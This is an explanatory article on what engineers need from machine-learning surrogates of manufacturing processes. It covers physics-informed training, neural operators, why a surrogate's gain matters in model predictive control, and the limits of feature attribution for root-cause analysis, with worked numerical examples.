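# Interpretability of machine-learning surrogates in manufacturing: what engineers need and what physics-aware models provide

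## What is a learned surrogate, and how is physics built into it?

A surrogate is a learned model that approximates a slower simulation or a costly measurement. Engineers fit it to examples that pair process settings with results, then use it to estimate the result for settings that nobody has simulated or measured. In manufacturing, the settings might be laser power and travel speed, and the result might be the shape of a metal part after it cools. Many surrogates are neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why a part bent. Interpretability research studies how well people can understand such models. One popular proposal is to build the physics of the process into the model, in the hope that its internal quantities will then correspond to physical causes.

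In *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, Giacomini and Díez (2026) express the basic idea of a surrogate as x(μ) ≈ S(μ), where μ is the list of input settings, x(μ) is the true output and S is a function that replaces it and takes less computation. The term can cause confusion because in explainable AI a "surrogate" is a simple, readable stand-in for an opaque model (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*). An engineering surrogate is usually harder to read than the simulation behind it.

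### Why factories use surrogates

Directed energy deposition (DED) is a form of metal 3D printing in which a laser or an electric arc melts powder or wire as it lands on the part. The new metal arrives near its melting point, while the metal underneath is much cooler. As the new layer cools, it shrinks, but the material below resists. This locks in forces (residual stress) that pull the part out of shape (distortion).

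Engineers can predict the distortion with the finite element method, which divides the part into small cells and solves the equations of heat and force across them at each time step, but this is slow. In *FLARE*, Thiamchaiboonthawee, Nehme and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple DED part, two concentric rings one layer high, on a mesh of about 32,000 points over roughly 500 time steps. One run took about 2.5 hours on 16 processor cores. Their surrogate predicted the displacement of the cooled part in 1.45 seconds, about 6,200 times faster.

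That ratio leaves out the time needed to generate the training data. Eighty simulations at 2.5 hours each take 200 hours, and training the network on a graphics processor takes another 1.25 hours, so the surrogate saves time overall only if someone needs more than about eighty predictions.

Tuning a process often requires many simulations. *FLARE* (2025), unrelated to the other work of that name, reports that each simulation of laser powder-bed fusion (where a laser melts patterns into thin layers of metal powder) takes several minutes to hours, and a design problem can need hundreds of them. Models that follow the flow of the molten metal are far slower. *Real-time distortion prediction in metallic additive manufacturing via a physics-informed neural operator* (Tian, Mu and colleagues, 2025) cites two or three weeks of computing for one second of deposition. *Bridging Physics and Data in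 Metal Powder Bed Fusion* (Depaoli, Ponzio and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional solvers have to repeat the calculation whenever the design or a process setting changes, which makes them hard to use for feedback control during a build.

Surrogates can also save computing time outside printing. *Learning Large Scale Industrial Physics Simulations* (Casenave, 2025) describes work at the engine maker Safran on strain and stress in turbine blades. Running the initial 200 simulations took 7 days and 9 hours on 48 cores. A surrogate built from these simulations then ran 1,008 further cases, with relative errors of 1–2% and a 600-fold speed-up.

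### The equations behind a printed part

A governing equation is a physical law, in mathematical form, that the process obeys. For the temperature of a printed part it is the heat conduction equation:

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + Q

Here T is temperature, t is time, ρ is density, c is specific heat (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), k is thermal conductivity and Q is the heat the laser delivers per unit of volume. According to the equation, the heat stored in each small piece of metal equals the heat that flows in from the surrounding metal, minus the heat that flows out, plus the heat the laser adds. The equation also needs boundary conditions, so Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues fix the temperature at the bottom of the base plate and let the other surfaces lose heat to the air.

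Their simulation then uses the temperature to calculate stress and strain. It solves a balance of forces, ∇·σ + b = 0, where σ is stress and b stands for forces such as weight. It splits the strain (the local stretching of the metal) into elastic, plastic and thermal parts. The thermal part is β(T − T₀), where β is the coefficient of thermal expansion and T₀ is the temperature at which the metal is free of stress. For fresh metal they set T₀ to the melting temperature, so every degree of cooling adds contraction. At each time step the simulation passes the temperature field to the mechanical calculation, but the mechanical results do not affect the temperature.

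In the simulation, an engineer can follow a causal chain from laser power to temperature to thermal strain to stress to distortion. A surrogate is traceable if someone can follow its predictions back through the model to the physical causes that produced them.

The surrogate of Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues has no equations of heat or force built into it. Its training compares predicted displacement with simulated displacement and adds a rule that ties the network's weights to the process settings. The surrogate learns physics only from the simulated examples, which include the simulation's simplifications. The simulation adds metal wherever the laser path goes, whether or not the metal would melt there, so it returns a displacement field even for settings that could not produce a part. Such settings made up 42% of those in the dataset, and the group trained a separate classifier to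 flag them.

### The residual and the loss

Building the equation into training requires a measure of how badly a prediction violates it. That measure is the residual, the amount by which a predicted field fails to satisfy the governing equation. For a predicted temperature T̂ it is

r = ρc ∂T̂/∂t − ∇·(k∇T̂) − Q

*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) describes two common ways to compute the derivatives: automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the network, and finite differences, which suit predictions on a grid.

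For example, suppose a thin steel bar has insulated sides, so heat flows only along its length, and no laser is heating it (Q = 0). Rounded values for the metal are ρc = 5 × 10⁶ J/(m³·K) and k = 30 W/(m·K). A surrogate predicts 850, 800 and 770 °C at three points spaced 2 mm apart along the bar, and 802.4 °C at the middle point 0.1 seconds later.

- Heat stored: 5 × 10⁶ × (802.4 − 800) / 0.1 = 1.2 × 10⁸ W/m³
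- Heat conducted in: 30 × (850 − 2 × 800 + 770) / 0.002² = 1.5 × 10⁸ W/m³
- Residual: 1.2 × 10⁸ − 1.5 × 10⁸ − 0 = −3 × 10⁷ W/m³

A fifth of the incoming heat has disappeared. A prediction of 803.0 °C would have closed the budget.

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. The combined loss adds the residual to the usual error against data:

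L = (1/N) Σ (T̂ᵢ − Tᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σ rⱼ²

The first term is the mean squared error at N points where the temperature is known. The second is the mean squared residual at M other points, called collocation points, where the true temperature can be unknown. The number λ sets the weight of the physics relative to the data, and *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025) describes it as another adjustable setting.

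This makes the equation a soft constraint, because the penalty on the residual during training discourages violations but does not rule them out. For the bar, dividing the residual by ρc expresses it in degrees per second (the −3 × 10⁷ above becomes −6). Suppose the other temperatures are fixed and a slightly faulty sensor reads 802.0 °C at the middle point, where the equation requires 803.0 °C. The loss at that point is (T̂ − 802)² + λ[10(T̂ − 803)]². With λ = 0.01 the loss is smallest at 802.5 °C, which leaves a residual of −5 degrees per second. With λ = 1 it is smallest at 802.99 °C, with a residual of about −0.1. No finite λ brings the residual to zero while the sensor reading differs from the value the equation requires. The effect of λ also depends on the units of the residual. The squared residual of the original prediction is 9 × 10¹⁴ when the residual is in watts per cubic metre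 and 36 when it is in degrees per second, so a value of λ means little unless the reader knows how the builder scaled the equation.

A zero residual also does not guarantee correct temperatures. The residual depends only on temperature differences, so lowering all four predicted temperatures by 100 °C does not change it. Determining the actual temperatures requires known values at the ends of the bar or at the initial time. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the model's assumptions determine it uniquely, and the heat equation alone does not make the bar's temperature identifiable.

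### Four ways to add physics

The most familiar method is the penalty in the loss. Its best-known form is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which is trained with the residual of a governing equation in its loss. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) built networks that take a position and a time and return the solution there. One of their tests was Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow that develops a steep front. Given 100 known values at the edges and the start, and 10,000 collocation points inside, a nine-layer network came within 0.07% of the exact solution after about a minute of training. With 2,000 collocation points, the error was 6.6%. They noted that no theory guarantees that training reaches the best solution. PINNs also fail to train in several well-documented ways, and each one typically covers a single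 case, such as one part under one heat source.

A penalty can encode physical rules other than differential equations. *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing* (2026) deals with polymer printing, where a nozzle lays down strands of molten plastic that fuse where they touch. Its loss penalises predictions in which the bond between strands is wider than is geometrically possible, or the finished part is more porous than it was at the start. Another term penalises predictions in which better bonds do not make stronger parts.

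A hard constraint builds the physics into the architecture, so that no choice of weights can violate it. Depaoli and colleagues give a construction for the starting temperature. In its simplest form it reads

T̂(x, t) = T₀(x) + t · NN(x, t)

where T₀(x) is now the known temperature at the start and NN is the network's raw output. At t = 0 the second term vanishes, and the prediction is exact whatever the network computes. The guarantee covers only what the designer built in. This model starts at the right temperature and is free to break the heat equation a moment later. The review *Physics-informed machine learning* mentions the more ambitious possibility of architectures that automatically satisfy some of the invariants of a physical system, such as conservation laws.

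Hybrid models combine physical equations with a learned component and use both to make predictions. *Exploring Efficient Quantification of Modeling Uncertainties with Differentiable Physics-Informed Machine Learning Architectures* (2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel designs. In a sequential design, a network might estimate the share of laser power that the metal absorbs, which is hard to measure, and a heat solver would use that estimate to compute temperatures. In a parallel design, a simplified heat model might give a rough temperature and a network would correct it. Sequential designs are awkward to train because the loss must be differentiated through the physical model.

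The least intrusive way to build physics into a surrogate is to choose inputs that already have physical meaning. In the DED data of Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, the laser power runs from 5 to 10 kW and the speed from 5 to 10 mm/s. A run at 5 kW and 5 mm/s and a run at 10 kW and 10 mm/s both deliver 1 kilojoule per millimetre of track. If a modeller supplies this ratio of power to speed as an input, the network doesn't have to learn it from a small dataset, but nothing constrains how the network uses it. Watson et al., in *Machine Learning with Physics Knowledge for Prediction*, go further and treat data itself as a form of physical knowledge. On that view even a purely data-driven surrogate contains some physics, which is a fair description of where its accuracy comes from but doesn't make the inside of the model any easier to interpret.

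### Neural operators

A neural operator is a network that maps a whole input function, such as a temperature history, to an output field. It can therefore cover a family of problems, whereas a PINN covers one. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) gives the example of physical systems with different boundary conditions, material coefficients and geometries. Depaoli and colleagues point out that neural operators need a large and varied set of training simulations.

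One widely used design, which *DeepONet* (2019) introduced, consists of two networks. The branch network takes the input function, sampled at a set of sensor points, and outputs p numbers b₁ … bₚ. The trunk network takes a location x and outputs p numbers t₁(x) … tₚ(x). The prediction at x is the sum of their products:

G(x) = b₁t₁(x) + b₂t₂(x) + … + bₚtₚ(x)

Suppose a DeepONet with p = 2 predicts the deflection of a plate in millimetres along its length, from x = 0 to x = 1, and that after training t₁(x) = x and t₂(x) = x². One temperature history yields b = (0.1, 0.4), so the deflection is 0.15 mm in the middle and 0.5 mm at the tip. A cooler history yields b = (0.1, 0.2), and the tip deflects by 0.3 mm. The trunk supplies the shapes, and the branch sets the weight of each. Every prediction the network can make is a weighted sum of the trunk outputs, which *The Error of Deep Operator Networks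 Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) calls basis functions. The network learns these shapes in training, and its design doesn't require any of them to match a physical mode, so x² need not be the plate's bending mode.

In the ring-shaped parts described earlier, a DeepONet explained 88–93% of the variance in displacement, depending on direction, while the group's own method explained 92–95%. Modellers can add a residual penalty to a neural operator, as to any other network. Tian and colleagues did this for wire-arc printing and concluded that their surrogate lets users trace how thermal history, stress and distortion are related.

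A more basic question is whether these networks learn the underlying equation or the algorithm that produced their training data. The data nearly always come from a numerical solver, which only approximates the equation. *Numerical Neural Operator* (2026) raises this question for neural operators and describes it as largely unanswered.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish interpretability from explainability. They define interpretability as how well people can understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as whether people can connect that understanding to what they already know about the physical system. Either can be intrinsic, meaning that the designer built it into the model, or post-hoc, meaning that an analyst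 obtains it by applying a technique to the finished model.

A one-line formula for distortion in terms of temperature is intrinsically interpretable because a reader can see how a ten-degree change affects distortion. A deep network doesn't show this directly, so a typical post-hoc explanation uses attribution scores, which rank the inputs by how much each contributed to a prediction.

An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what the model computes. A post-hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful, a problem that a readable formula avoids. For example, an attribution method might rank laser power as the most important input for a warped part. A process engineer will probably accept this, since heat causes warping. But if the operators who generated the data always changed speed along with power, the network may rely on speed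 alone, and power may still get the highest score. Palar and colleagues list highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation tools handle badly, and such inputs are normal in factories, where people adjust several settings together.

Not every surrogate needs to be interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues accept a black box whose only job is to speed up an existing model, provided that it reproduces that model accurately and that its users understand where it stops being valid. Finding the cause of a defect is a different job, and it is usually the one people have in mind when they call a surrogate "physically interpretable". That phrase can stand for any of four claims:

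1. **The output nearly obeys the governing equation.** Anyone can check this by computing the residual.
2. **A named intermediate quantity matches the real one.** An intermediate quantity is a named physical value, such as temperature, that a model outputs on the way to its final prediction. The check is a comparison with a measurement or a trusted simulation.
3. **Hidden activations encode the quantity.** Hidden activations are the unnamed numbers inside a network's layers. The check is a probe, a simple model that an analyst fits to the activations to see whether the quantity can be read from them. A probe needs a baseline, which a null network provides: an untrained or differently trained network that goes through the same test.
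4. **The prediction depends on the quantity as the process does.** The check is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal value, made to see what it affects.

Tracing a defect to its cause requires claim 4. Claims 1 to 3 do not imply it, even together. An example with a heated bar and two very small models proves this.

The bar is 100 mm long, free to expand, and stands in a room at 20 °C. A heater supplies P watts, and the bar loses 20 watts for every degree it is above room temperature, so it settles where P = 20(T − 20). It lengthens by 0.0012 mm per degree. At 2,000 watts it reaches 120 °C and grows by 0.12 mm. Both models output a temperature, T̂ = 20 + P/20, and then a change in length:

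- Model A: length change = 0.0012 × (T̂ − 20)
- Model B: length change = 0.00006 × P

The two models agree at every power. In both, the temperature satisfies the heat balance with zero residual, equals the real temperature, and is one of the model's internal values, so a probe would recover it perfectly. Claims 1, 2 and 3 therefore hold for both models.

Now someone switches on a fan, and the bar loses 40 watts per degree instead of 20. It settles at 70 °C and grows by only 0.06 mm. An engineer with a thermal camera overwrites T̂ with the measured 70 °C. Model A then correctly predicts 0.06 mm, but model B still predicts 0.12 mm because it doesn't calculate length from temperature. Training on data from before the fan was switched on could not have favoured model A, since both models have zero data error and zero residual, so their combined loss is the same at any value of λ.

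## What must engineers know before a surrogate adjusts a process?

In control engineering, gain is the change in output per unit change in input. In the heated-bar example, model B's gain is correct until someone switches on the fan, after which it is twice the real gain. A controller depends on the gain every time it changes a setting, but a surrogate with a small average error can still have a badly wrong gain.

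### How a controller uses a surrogate

In feedback control, a sensor measures the output, and a controller compares it with the target and changes an input to reduce the difference. To calculate the size of that change, the controller needs the gain, which is how much the output changes per unit of input. If one extra watt of laser power raises the temperature of the metal by 7 degrees, a shortfall of 14 degrees requires 2 more watts. A surrogate can supply the gain when it varies with the operating conditions.

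Model predictive control (MPC) plans several moves ahead. Piche, Keeler and colleagues, in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (1999), put the number of installations at more than 2,000, in refineries, chemical plants, paper mills and food factories. The controller repeats one cycle:

1. It reads the current state of the process from the sensors.
2. An optimiser proposes a sequence of future inputs, and the model predicts the outputs that would follow.
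3. The optimiser changes the sequence until it finds the lowest cost that respects the limits on inputs and outputs.
4. The controller applies the first input of that sequence and discards the rest.
5. At the next time step it measures again and starts over.

A basic version of the cost is

J = Σ [(yᵢ − y*)² + (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)²]

where yᵢ is the predicted output i steps ahead, y* is the target and uᵢ is the input. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises abrupt moves.

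Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, used a DeepONet in this cycle. The controller had to keep the hottest point on a steel plate between 760 and 800 K while a laser followed a fixed path, and it could adjust only the laser power, from 0 to 20 W. A detailed heat simulation replaced both the plate and the thermal camera. At each step the controller read the peak temperature and the temperatures at the next five laser positions. The surrogate then predicted the peak temperature over five steps for each power sequence the optimiser tried. The controller applied the first power value in the chosen sequence, and the simulation advanced by 0.125 milliseconds. The optimiser needed an average of 16 rounds per step, and each round used the surrogate's gain, which is the derivative of the predicted temperature with respect to power.

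### Why the gain matters more than the average error

An example process has a true gain of +2, an output that starts at 0 and a target of 10. The controller divides each error (target minus output) by the surrogate's gain and changes the input by the result.

| Surrogate's gain | Error at each step |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10, 30, 90, 270 |
| +1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
| +2 | 10, 0 |
| +4 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

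With a surrogate gain of −1, the controller lowers the input by 10 when it should raise it. The output falls to −20, the error grows to 30, and the next correction is three times as large in the same wrong direction. With a gain of +1, the controller moves the input in the right direction but twice as far as it should, so the output oscillates without getting closer to the target.

If g is the true gain and ĝ the surrogate's, a correction of e/ĝ changes the output by g·e/ĝ, so the next error is

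e_next = (1 − g/ĝ) · e

The errors shrink only if g/ĝ lies between 0 and 2, so the surrogate's gain must have the right sign and be more than half the true size. Too large a gain only slows the controller down. Engineers often add a safety factor by applying only a fraction α of each correction, which changes the multiplier to 1 − αg/ĝ. With α = 0.5, the surrogate with gain +1 reaches the target in one step. The surrogate with gain −1 still doubles the error at each step, and its error grows for any positive α.

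A constant offset does much less harm. If a surrogate predicts 5 units too high everywhere, its average error is 5, but its gain is correct. This controller works from the measured error, so it still reaches the target in one step.

An engineer can check a gain without looking inside the network by changing the input slightly in both the surrogate and the simulator and comparing the responses. Halilovic and colleagues did this at points along a spiral path. The surrogate's gain had the right sign at every point, but its size was off by 2.8 K per watt on average, where a typical value was about 7. They consider this sufficient because their optimiser tolerates errors in the size of a derivative when the direction is right. That argument applies to the search for a plan, but the plan also has to suit the plate. In the simple controller above, a surrogate gain of 4.2 when the true gain is 7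 would turn an error of 10 into −6.7, and any surrogate gain below 3.5 would make the errors grow. The training data also included spirals, so the check provides little evidence about unfamiliar paths.

### How plant records hide a wrong gain

A factory that runs steadily produces poor data for learning gains because its inputs barely vary. Suppose the process with gain +2 runs with inputs between 4.9 and 5.1, and unrelated disturbances scatter the output with a standard deviation of 1. On these records, a surrogate with the correct gain has a root-mean-square error of 1.00, and one with a gain of −1 and the same average output has an error of about 1.01. That difference is too small to justify rejecting the second surrogate. If the inputs had ranged from 0 to 10, its error would have been 8.7.

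Records from a plant under feedback can be worse still. Suppose an operator keeps the input one unit below normal for every unit that the output is above target. After a disturbance that would have raised the output by 3, the plant settles with the input at −1 and the output at +1, both measured from their normal values. After a disturbance of −6, the input settles at +2 and the output at −2. All such points lie on the line "output = −input", so a surrogate can fit them perfectly with a gain of −1, which reflects the operator's rule rather than the input's effect on the output. Piche and colleagues mention that many practitioners ignored historical data partly because it came from plants under closed-loop control.

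Ordinary training does not prevent this. A patent document from the European Patent Office describes the standard procedure as minimising model error on historical data, with little or no attention to the accuracy of the derivative.

The remedy is to vary the inputs deliberately. For surrogates of simulated crystallisers, *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) recommends drawing random inputs from their permitted ranges and holding them for different lengths of time. Each of its training sets contains 100,000 samples. Varying inputs this way takes only computing time in a simulator, but it disturbs production on a running plant, and Piche and colleagues call such tests impractical across several operating regions. Their example was a polyethylene reactor that switched products every few days. Two years of its records covered every product,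 so the inputs had already varied a good deal without special tests.

### Networks with limits on their gain

When plant tests are too expensive, an engineer can restrict the gain in advance. Piche and colleagues, of the control supplier Pavilion Technologies, let users set upper and lower bounds on the gain of a neural model. They used the method to control a Chevron polyethylene reactor with seven inputs and five outputs, where some gains varied tenfold or more over the operating range. They report that the controller halved both the variance of the main quality measure and the average time for a product change. These figures come from the supplier and are relative to the plant's earlier operation.

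Turner and Guiver argued in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003) that such precautions were inadequate. They worked for another supplier, AspenTech, and were promoting its product, but several of their objections are sound. A conventional network can have regions where its gain is zero, and a controller that divides by that gain calculates an infinite move. The gain can also change sign, which makes the controller close valves it should open. Training methods that check the gain at sample points can miss sign changes between them.

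Turner and Guiver instead built the limit into the network's formula. A typical unit computes log(cosh x) + 1.1x, whose slope is tanh x + 1.1. Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1. An engineer can calculate bounds on the whole network's gain from the weights and enforce them during training. The network extrapolates in a straight line beyond the data. On data from a polypropylene plant, the model explained 93% of the variance in melt flow index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows, and its predictions never reversed direction as hydrogen flow increased. Turner and Guiver reported more than 30 applications in polymer production.

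A decade later, *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) described a plant that already had a validated model of its chemical reactions, but its commercial controller still required a bounded-derivative network instead of that model.

A network is monotonic in an input if its output can only rise, or only fall, as that input increases. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) presents two ways to obtain this, through the architecture or through a penalty in the loss. Only the architecture imposes a hard constraint, which guarantees that the gain does not reverse at any input.

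Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding*, apply the architectural method to the pressure of molten plastic. Their networks output coefficients for a simple pressure equation instead of a pressure change directly, and a final function, log(1 + eˣ), keeps every coefficient positive. In that equation, more flow from the screw always raises the pressure in the chamber ahead of it, and a larger pressure drop towards the mould always lowers that pressure.

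Such a bound is a modest form of interpretability. The engineer still can't interpret the network's weights but knows one fact about its behaviour that holds for every input. How useful the bound is depends on how well the engineer understands the process. For example, if more heat first improves a part and then damages it, the true gain changes sign, which a monotonic network cannot represent.

### Range of validity, uncertainty and limits

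Halilovic and colleagues trained two surrogates that differed only in their training paths. The first was trained on smooth paths, and the second also on paths with sharp corners. On a diagonal path absent from both training sets, the surrogates' typical errors were almost equal, at 13.0 K for the first and 14.2 K for the second. An engineer who compared only these figures would have chosen the first.

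With the first surrogate in closed loop, the plate exceeded the 800 K limit by 51 K and stayed above it for 22 steps. With the second, it exceeded the limit by 1.4 K for one step. The first surrogate failed where the laser reversed direction and returned to metal it had just heated. It predicted temperatures up to 91 K too low there, so the controller didn't cut the power in time. A controller that holds the plate at 760 to 800 K is near the limit at every corner. The comparison of average errors did not reveal the problem because it used random power sequences, which rarely bring the plate close to 800 K just as the laser turns.

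Engineers therefore need to know the combinations of conditions over which a surrogate is valid. The laser power stayed within the 0 to 20 W covered by the training data, so a check on power alone would not have detected the problem. Closed-loop tests revealed it without examining the network's internals, but choosing the right test required knowing that heat accumulates at sharp turns.

Both training sets contained 320 simulations, so the corner paths added to the second set replaced smooth ones. The typical error on the spiral rose from 4.9 to 8.8 K, and with the second surrogate the plate slightly exceeded the 800 K limit on paths where it had not with the first. To allow for these errors, the group lowered the optimiser's target from 800 to 787 K. They chose this 13 K margin because 95% of the surrogate's underpredictions on held-out data were smaller than about 13 K. With the margin,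 the plate stayed below 800 K on all three test paths.

This is a simple use of calibrated uncertainty, meaning that errors exceed a stated bound as often as the model's builder claims. Engineers can test calibration by counting how often that happens, without interpreting the model, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the data. The 91 K error at the corner, for example, was seven times the margin.

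*Online Gate-Driven Flow Control in Resin Transfer Moulding Using a Neural-Network Surrogate* (Wright, Maclaren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates uncertainty while the process runs. In resin transfer moulding, a machine injects resin into a closed mould packed with dry fibre. Resin can race along the edges, reach the outlet early and trap air, and how much this happens varies between nominally identical parts. The method uses pressure sensors to update an estimate of how easily resin flows in each edge region, and its uncertainty. One surrogate predicts the sensor pressures, and another predicts how much of the mould will remain dry for each choice of injection pressure. The method treats the mismatch between surrogate and simulator as an extra source of error.

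They also proved from the flow equations that the shape of the resin front depends only on the time-averaged injection pressures, so the surrogates can take an average as input instead of a full pressure history. In simulated filling, the controller left much less of the mould dry, although the benefit depended heavily on the number and position of the auxiliary injection points. However, the controller chooses pressures using only the single best estimate, so they are no more conservative when its calculated uncertainty is high.

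### Stability, speed and a fallback

Stability depends on both the controller and the process, so a test needs a process that is independent of the surrogate. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026), which studies alternating plugs of gas and liquid in pipes, checks that its network responds to the control input. However, its closed-loop test uses the same network as both the controller's model and the simulated process. Such a test cannot expose a wrong gain. For example, if the surrogate with gain −1 also simulates the process, the error vanishes in one step.

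In a simulated drying process, a model's physical content alone did not predict how well it would control the process. *Mechanism-Guided Residual Lifting and Control Consistent Modeling for Pneumatic Drying Processes* (2025) compared four models in the same type of controller over 1,000 steps. The controller violated constraints 12.5% of the time with a calibrated physical model and 7.8% with a black-box network. A hybrid that combined physical knowledge with training focused on conditions near the process limits reduced the figure to 1.2%, but another model with a learned correction did worst, at 15.2%.

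Some researchers seek a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the network imitates the controller instead of the process. A certified bound limits how far its decisions can stray from those of the original controller, which is designed to tolerate errors of that size. Simulations of a reactor from 100 starting states were consistent with the guarantee. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) also trains a network to imitate a controller, and tracks a learned Lyapunov function, a quantity that should fall as the system settles. The network brought a simulated chemical process close to its target from all 100 starting states. Neither method requires anyone to understand the network's internal values.

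Both also save time. The certified network took 0.59 milliseconds per decision where the original took 20.73, and the second network was more than 3,000 times faster than the controller it copied. But an engineer has to measure speed over the whole control cycle. Halilovic and colleagues' surrogate made a prediction in 0.42 milliseconds, over a thousand times faster than the heat simulation, but the full optimisation took 41 milliseconds, about 330 times the interval between control steps. They therefore present the controller as a tool for design and validation, not for real-time use.

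In *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control*, Lu and Wen (2026) avoided that delay on a real welding robot by planning only one step ahead. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, predicted the height and width of each metal bead from torch speed and wire feed rate. At each step, the controller calculated the network's four gains, one for each pairing of input and output, then solved for the correction and applied a fraction of it. It also limited both inputs and how fast they could change. The training data, recorded ten times per second, covered 21 feed rates and 2,765 torch-speed settings.

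The robot built stainless-steel walls meant to be 110 mm long, 5.2 mm wide and 50 mm high. Because heat builds up as a wall grows, Lu and Wen retrained the network after each layer, with a penalty that kept its weights close to their previous values. Height and width were more consistent than with constant settings or a fixed formula. Retraining improved the height further, but the width remained sensitive to heat. These results are stronger evidence than a simulation can give, but they cover only one alloy and one simple shape. The process is also naturally stable, because heat always dissipates and bounded inputs cannot produce beads of unbounded size.

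A controller also needs a fallback for when its surrogate leaves the valid range. Turner and Guiver describe plants where a simpler model took over in such regions. This is better seen as ordinary engineering caution, though they regarded it as proof that neural networks were unfit for control. Ahlers and colleagues start from a simple controller whose correction is proportional to the error, then search for better settings in a small region around the best ones so far, shrinking the region whenever performance gets worse. A process can also drift out of range over months. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, recommend monitoring for this so that engineers can revalidate, update or retire a model.

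### When testing is enough

There is a good case that validation matters more than interpretability for a surrogate of a known simulator. Gambhir and colleagues point out that the original model already supplies most of the scientific explanation, and that tests in limiting regimes can show where the surrogate stops being valid. Their argument largely holds in process control, where an engineer with a simulator can measure gains, count errors, time the controller and run it in closed loop without examining the network's internals.

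The case is weaker if the simulator is wrong, because the surrogate then inherits the fault and still passes every test. DSPE's *Combining Physics and AI for Better and Faster Models* (2025), by three engineers at Sioux Technologies, reports surrogates that ran over 100 times faster than conventional solvers with less than 1% error. It also mentions early surrogates whose errors the team found only when it checked them against operating data.

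Some processes have no adequate simulator. Han, Taheri and Ko (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Semiconductor Film Deposition*, note that existing equations describe the reactions on a wafer's surface only in simplified form, and that experiments over a wider range of conditions would be slow and expensive. Published machine-learning results often lack a physical explanation, so engineers cannot be sure that the recommended settings are the best ones. For these processes, an interpretable model could give engineers a reason to expect a gain to hold in conditions that nobody has tried and that would be expensive to test.

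Operators also have to accept the controller. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reports that they sometimes switch off advanced controllers they do not understand or trust. Ahlers and colleagues give the same reason for slow adoption in injection moulding, so they keep the control law simple enough to draw as a curve and use the learned model only to tune it. In simulation, their approach matched or beat a standard tuning method over 20 rounds, with fewer costly trials.

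There is little direct evidence about what process engineers want. Both of these works rely on earlier literature, and the biopharmaceutical review's most specific testimony comes from one laboratory engineer, who stressed that it is important to understand and trust a model's results. The roadmap by Lee and colleagues and the conference round table behind Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, collect expert opinion. The round table's conditions for deployment include rigorous validation, quantified uncertainty and continued monitoring, which are mainly matters of testing. The roadmap puts more weight on explanation but warns that even an accurate model may not be trusted if its explanations don't reflect how the system behaves. It adds that a machine operator and a manager need different explanations.

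Engineers may not need to understand much of a model before they accept it. Piche and colleagues report high operator acceptance after two years at the Chevron reactor. They attribute acceptance across their installations to users' ability to set bounds on the gain, which let engineers used to linear models move gradually to a neural network.

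## What must a surrogate show to explain a defect?

When a part comes out faulty, an engineer may want three things from a surrogate. Detection determines whether the part is defective, classification identifies the defect's location and type, and root-cause analysis finds the cause whose removal would have prevented the defect.

A surrogate can detect or classify a defect from a symptom alone. For example, low torque on a welding spindle can indicate that metal is missing under the tool, but changing the torque reading would not mend the weld. To explain the defect, the surrogate must identify a cause, which is something without which the part would have been sound if everything else had stayed the same. The plant never made that sound part, so it has no record of it. Naming a cause therefore means predicting the result of an intervention, and accuracy on past parts is weak evidence that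 a surrogate can do this.

### Shapley values for a model with two inputs

Many attempts to get causes out of a surrogate start with feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. A common method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. The best-known version for machine learning is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. The share of input i is

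φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, a and b, the formula shrinks to

φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)]

Suppose a surrogate predicts a printed track's excess width, in tenths of a millimetre, as 2a + b + ab, where a is laser power and b is preheating of the base plate, both in steps above their normal settings. At a = 1 and b = 1, the prediction is 4. If power rises first, it adds 2, and preheating then adds another 2. If preheating rises first, it adds 1, and power then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives power a share of 2.5 and preheating a share of 1.5.

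The shares always add up to the difference between the surrogate's prediction and the baseline. But they only divide up the surrogate's output, and the plant may work differently.

### Two settings that always rise together

In a hypothetical plant, operators always raised power and preheating together, so a = b in every record, and each joint step widened the track by 2 tenths of a millimetre. Three simple surrogates fit these records perfectly: y = 2a, y = a + b and y = 2b. One track, printed at a = b = 3, is 6 tenths of a millimetre too wide.

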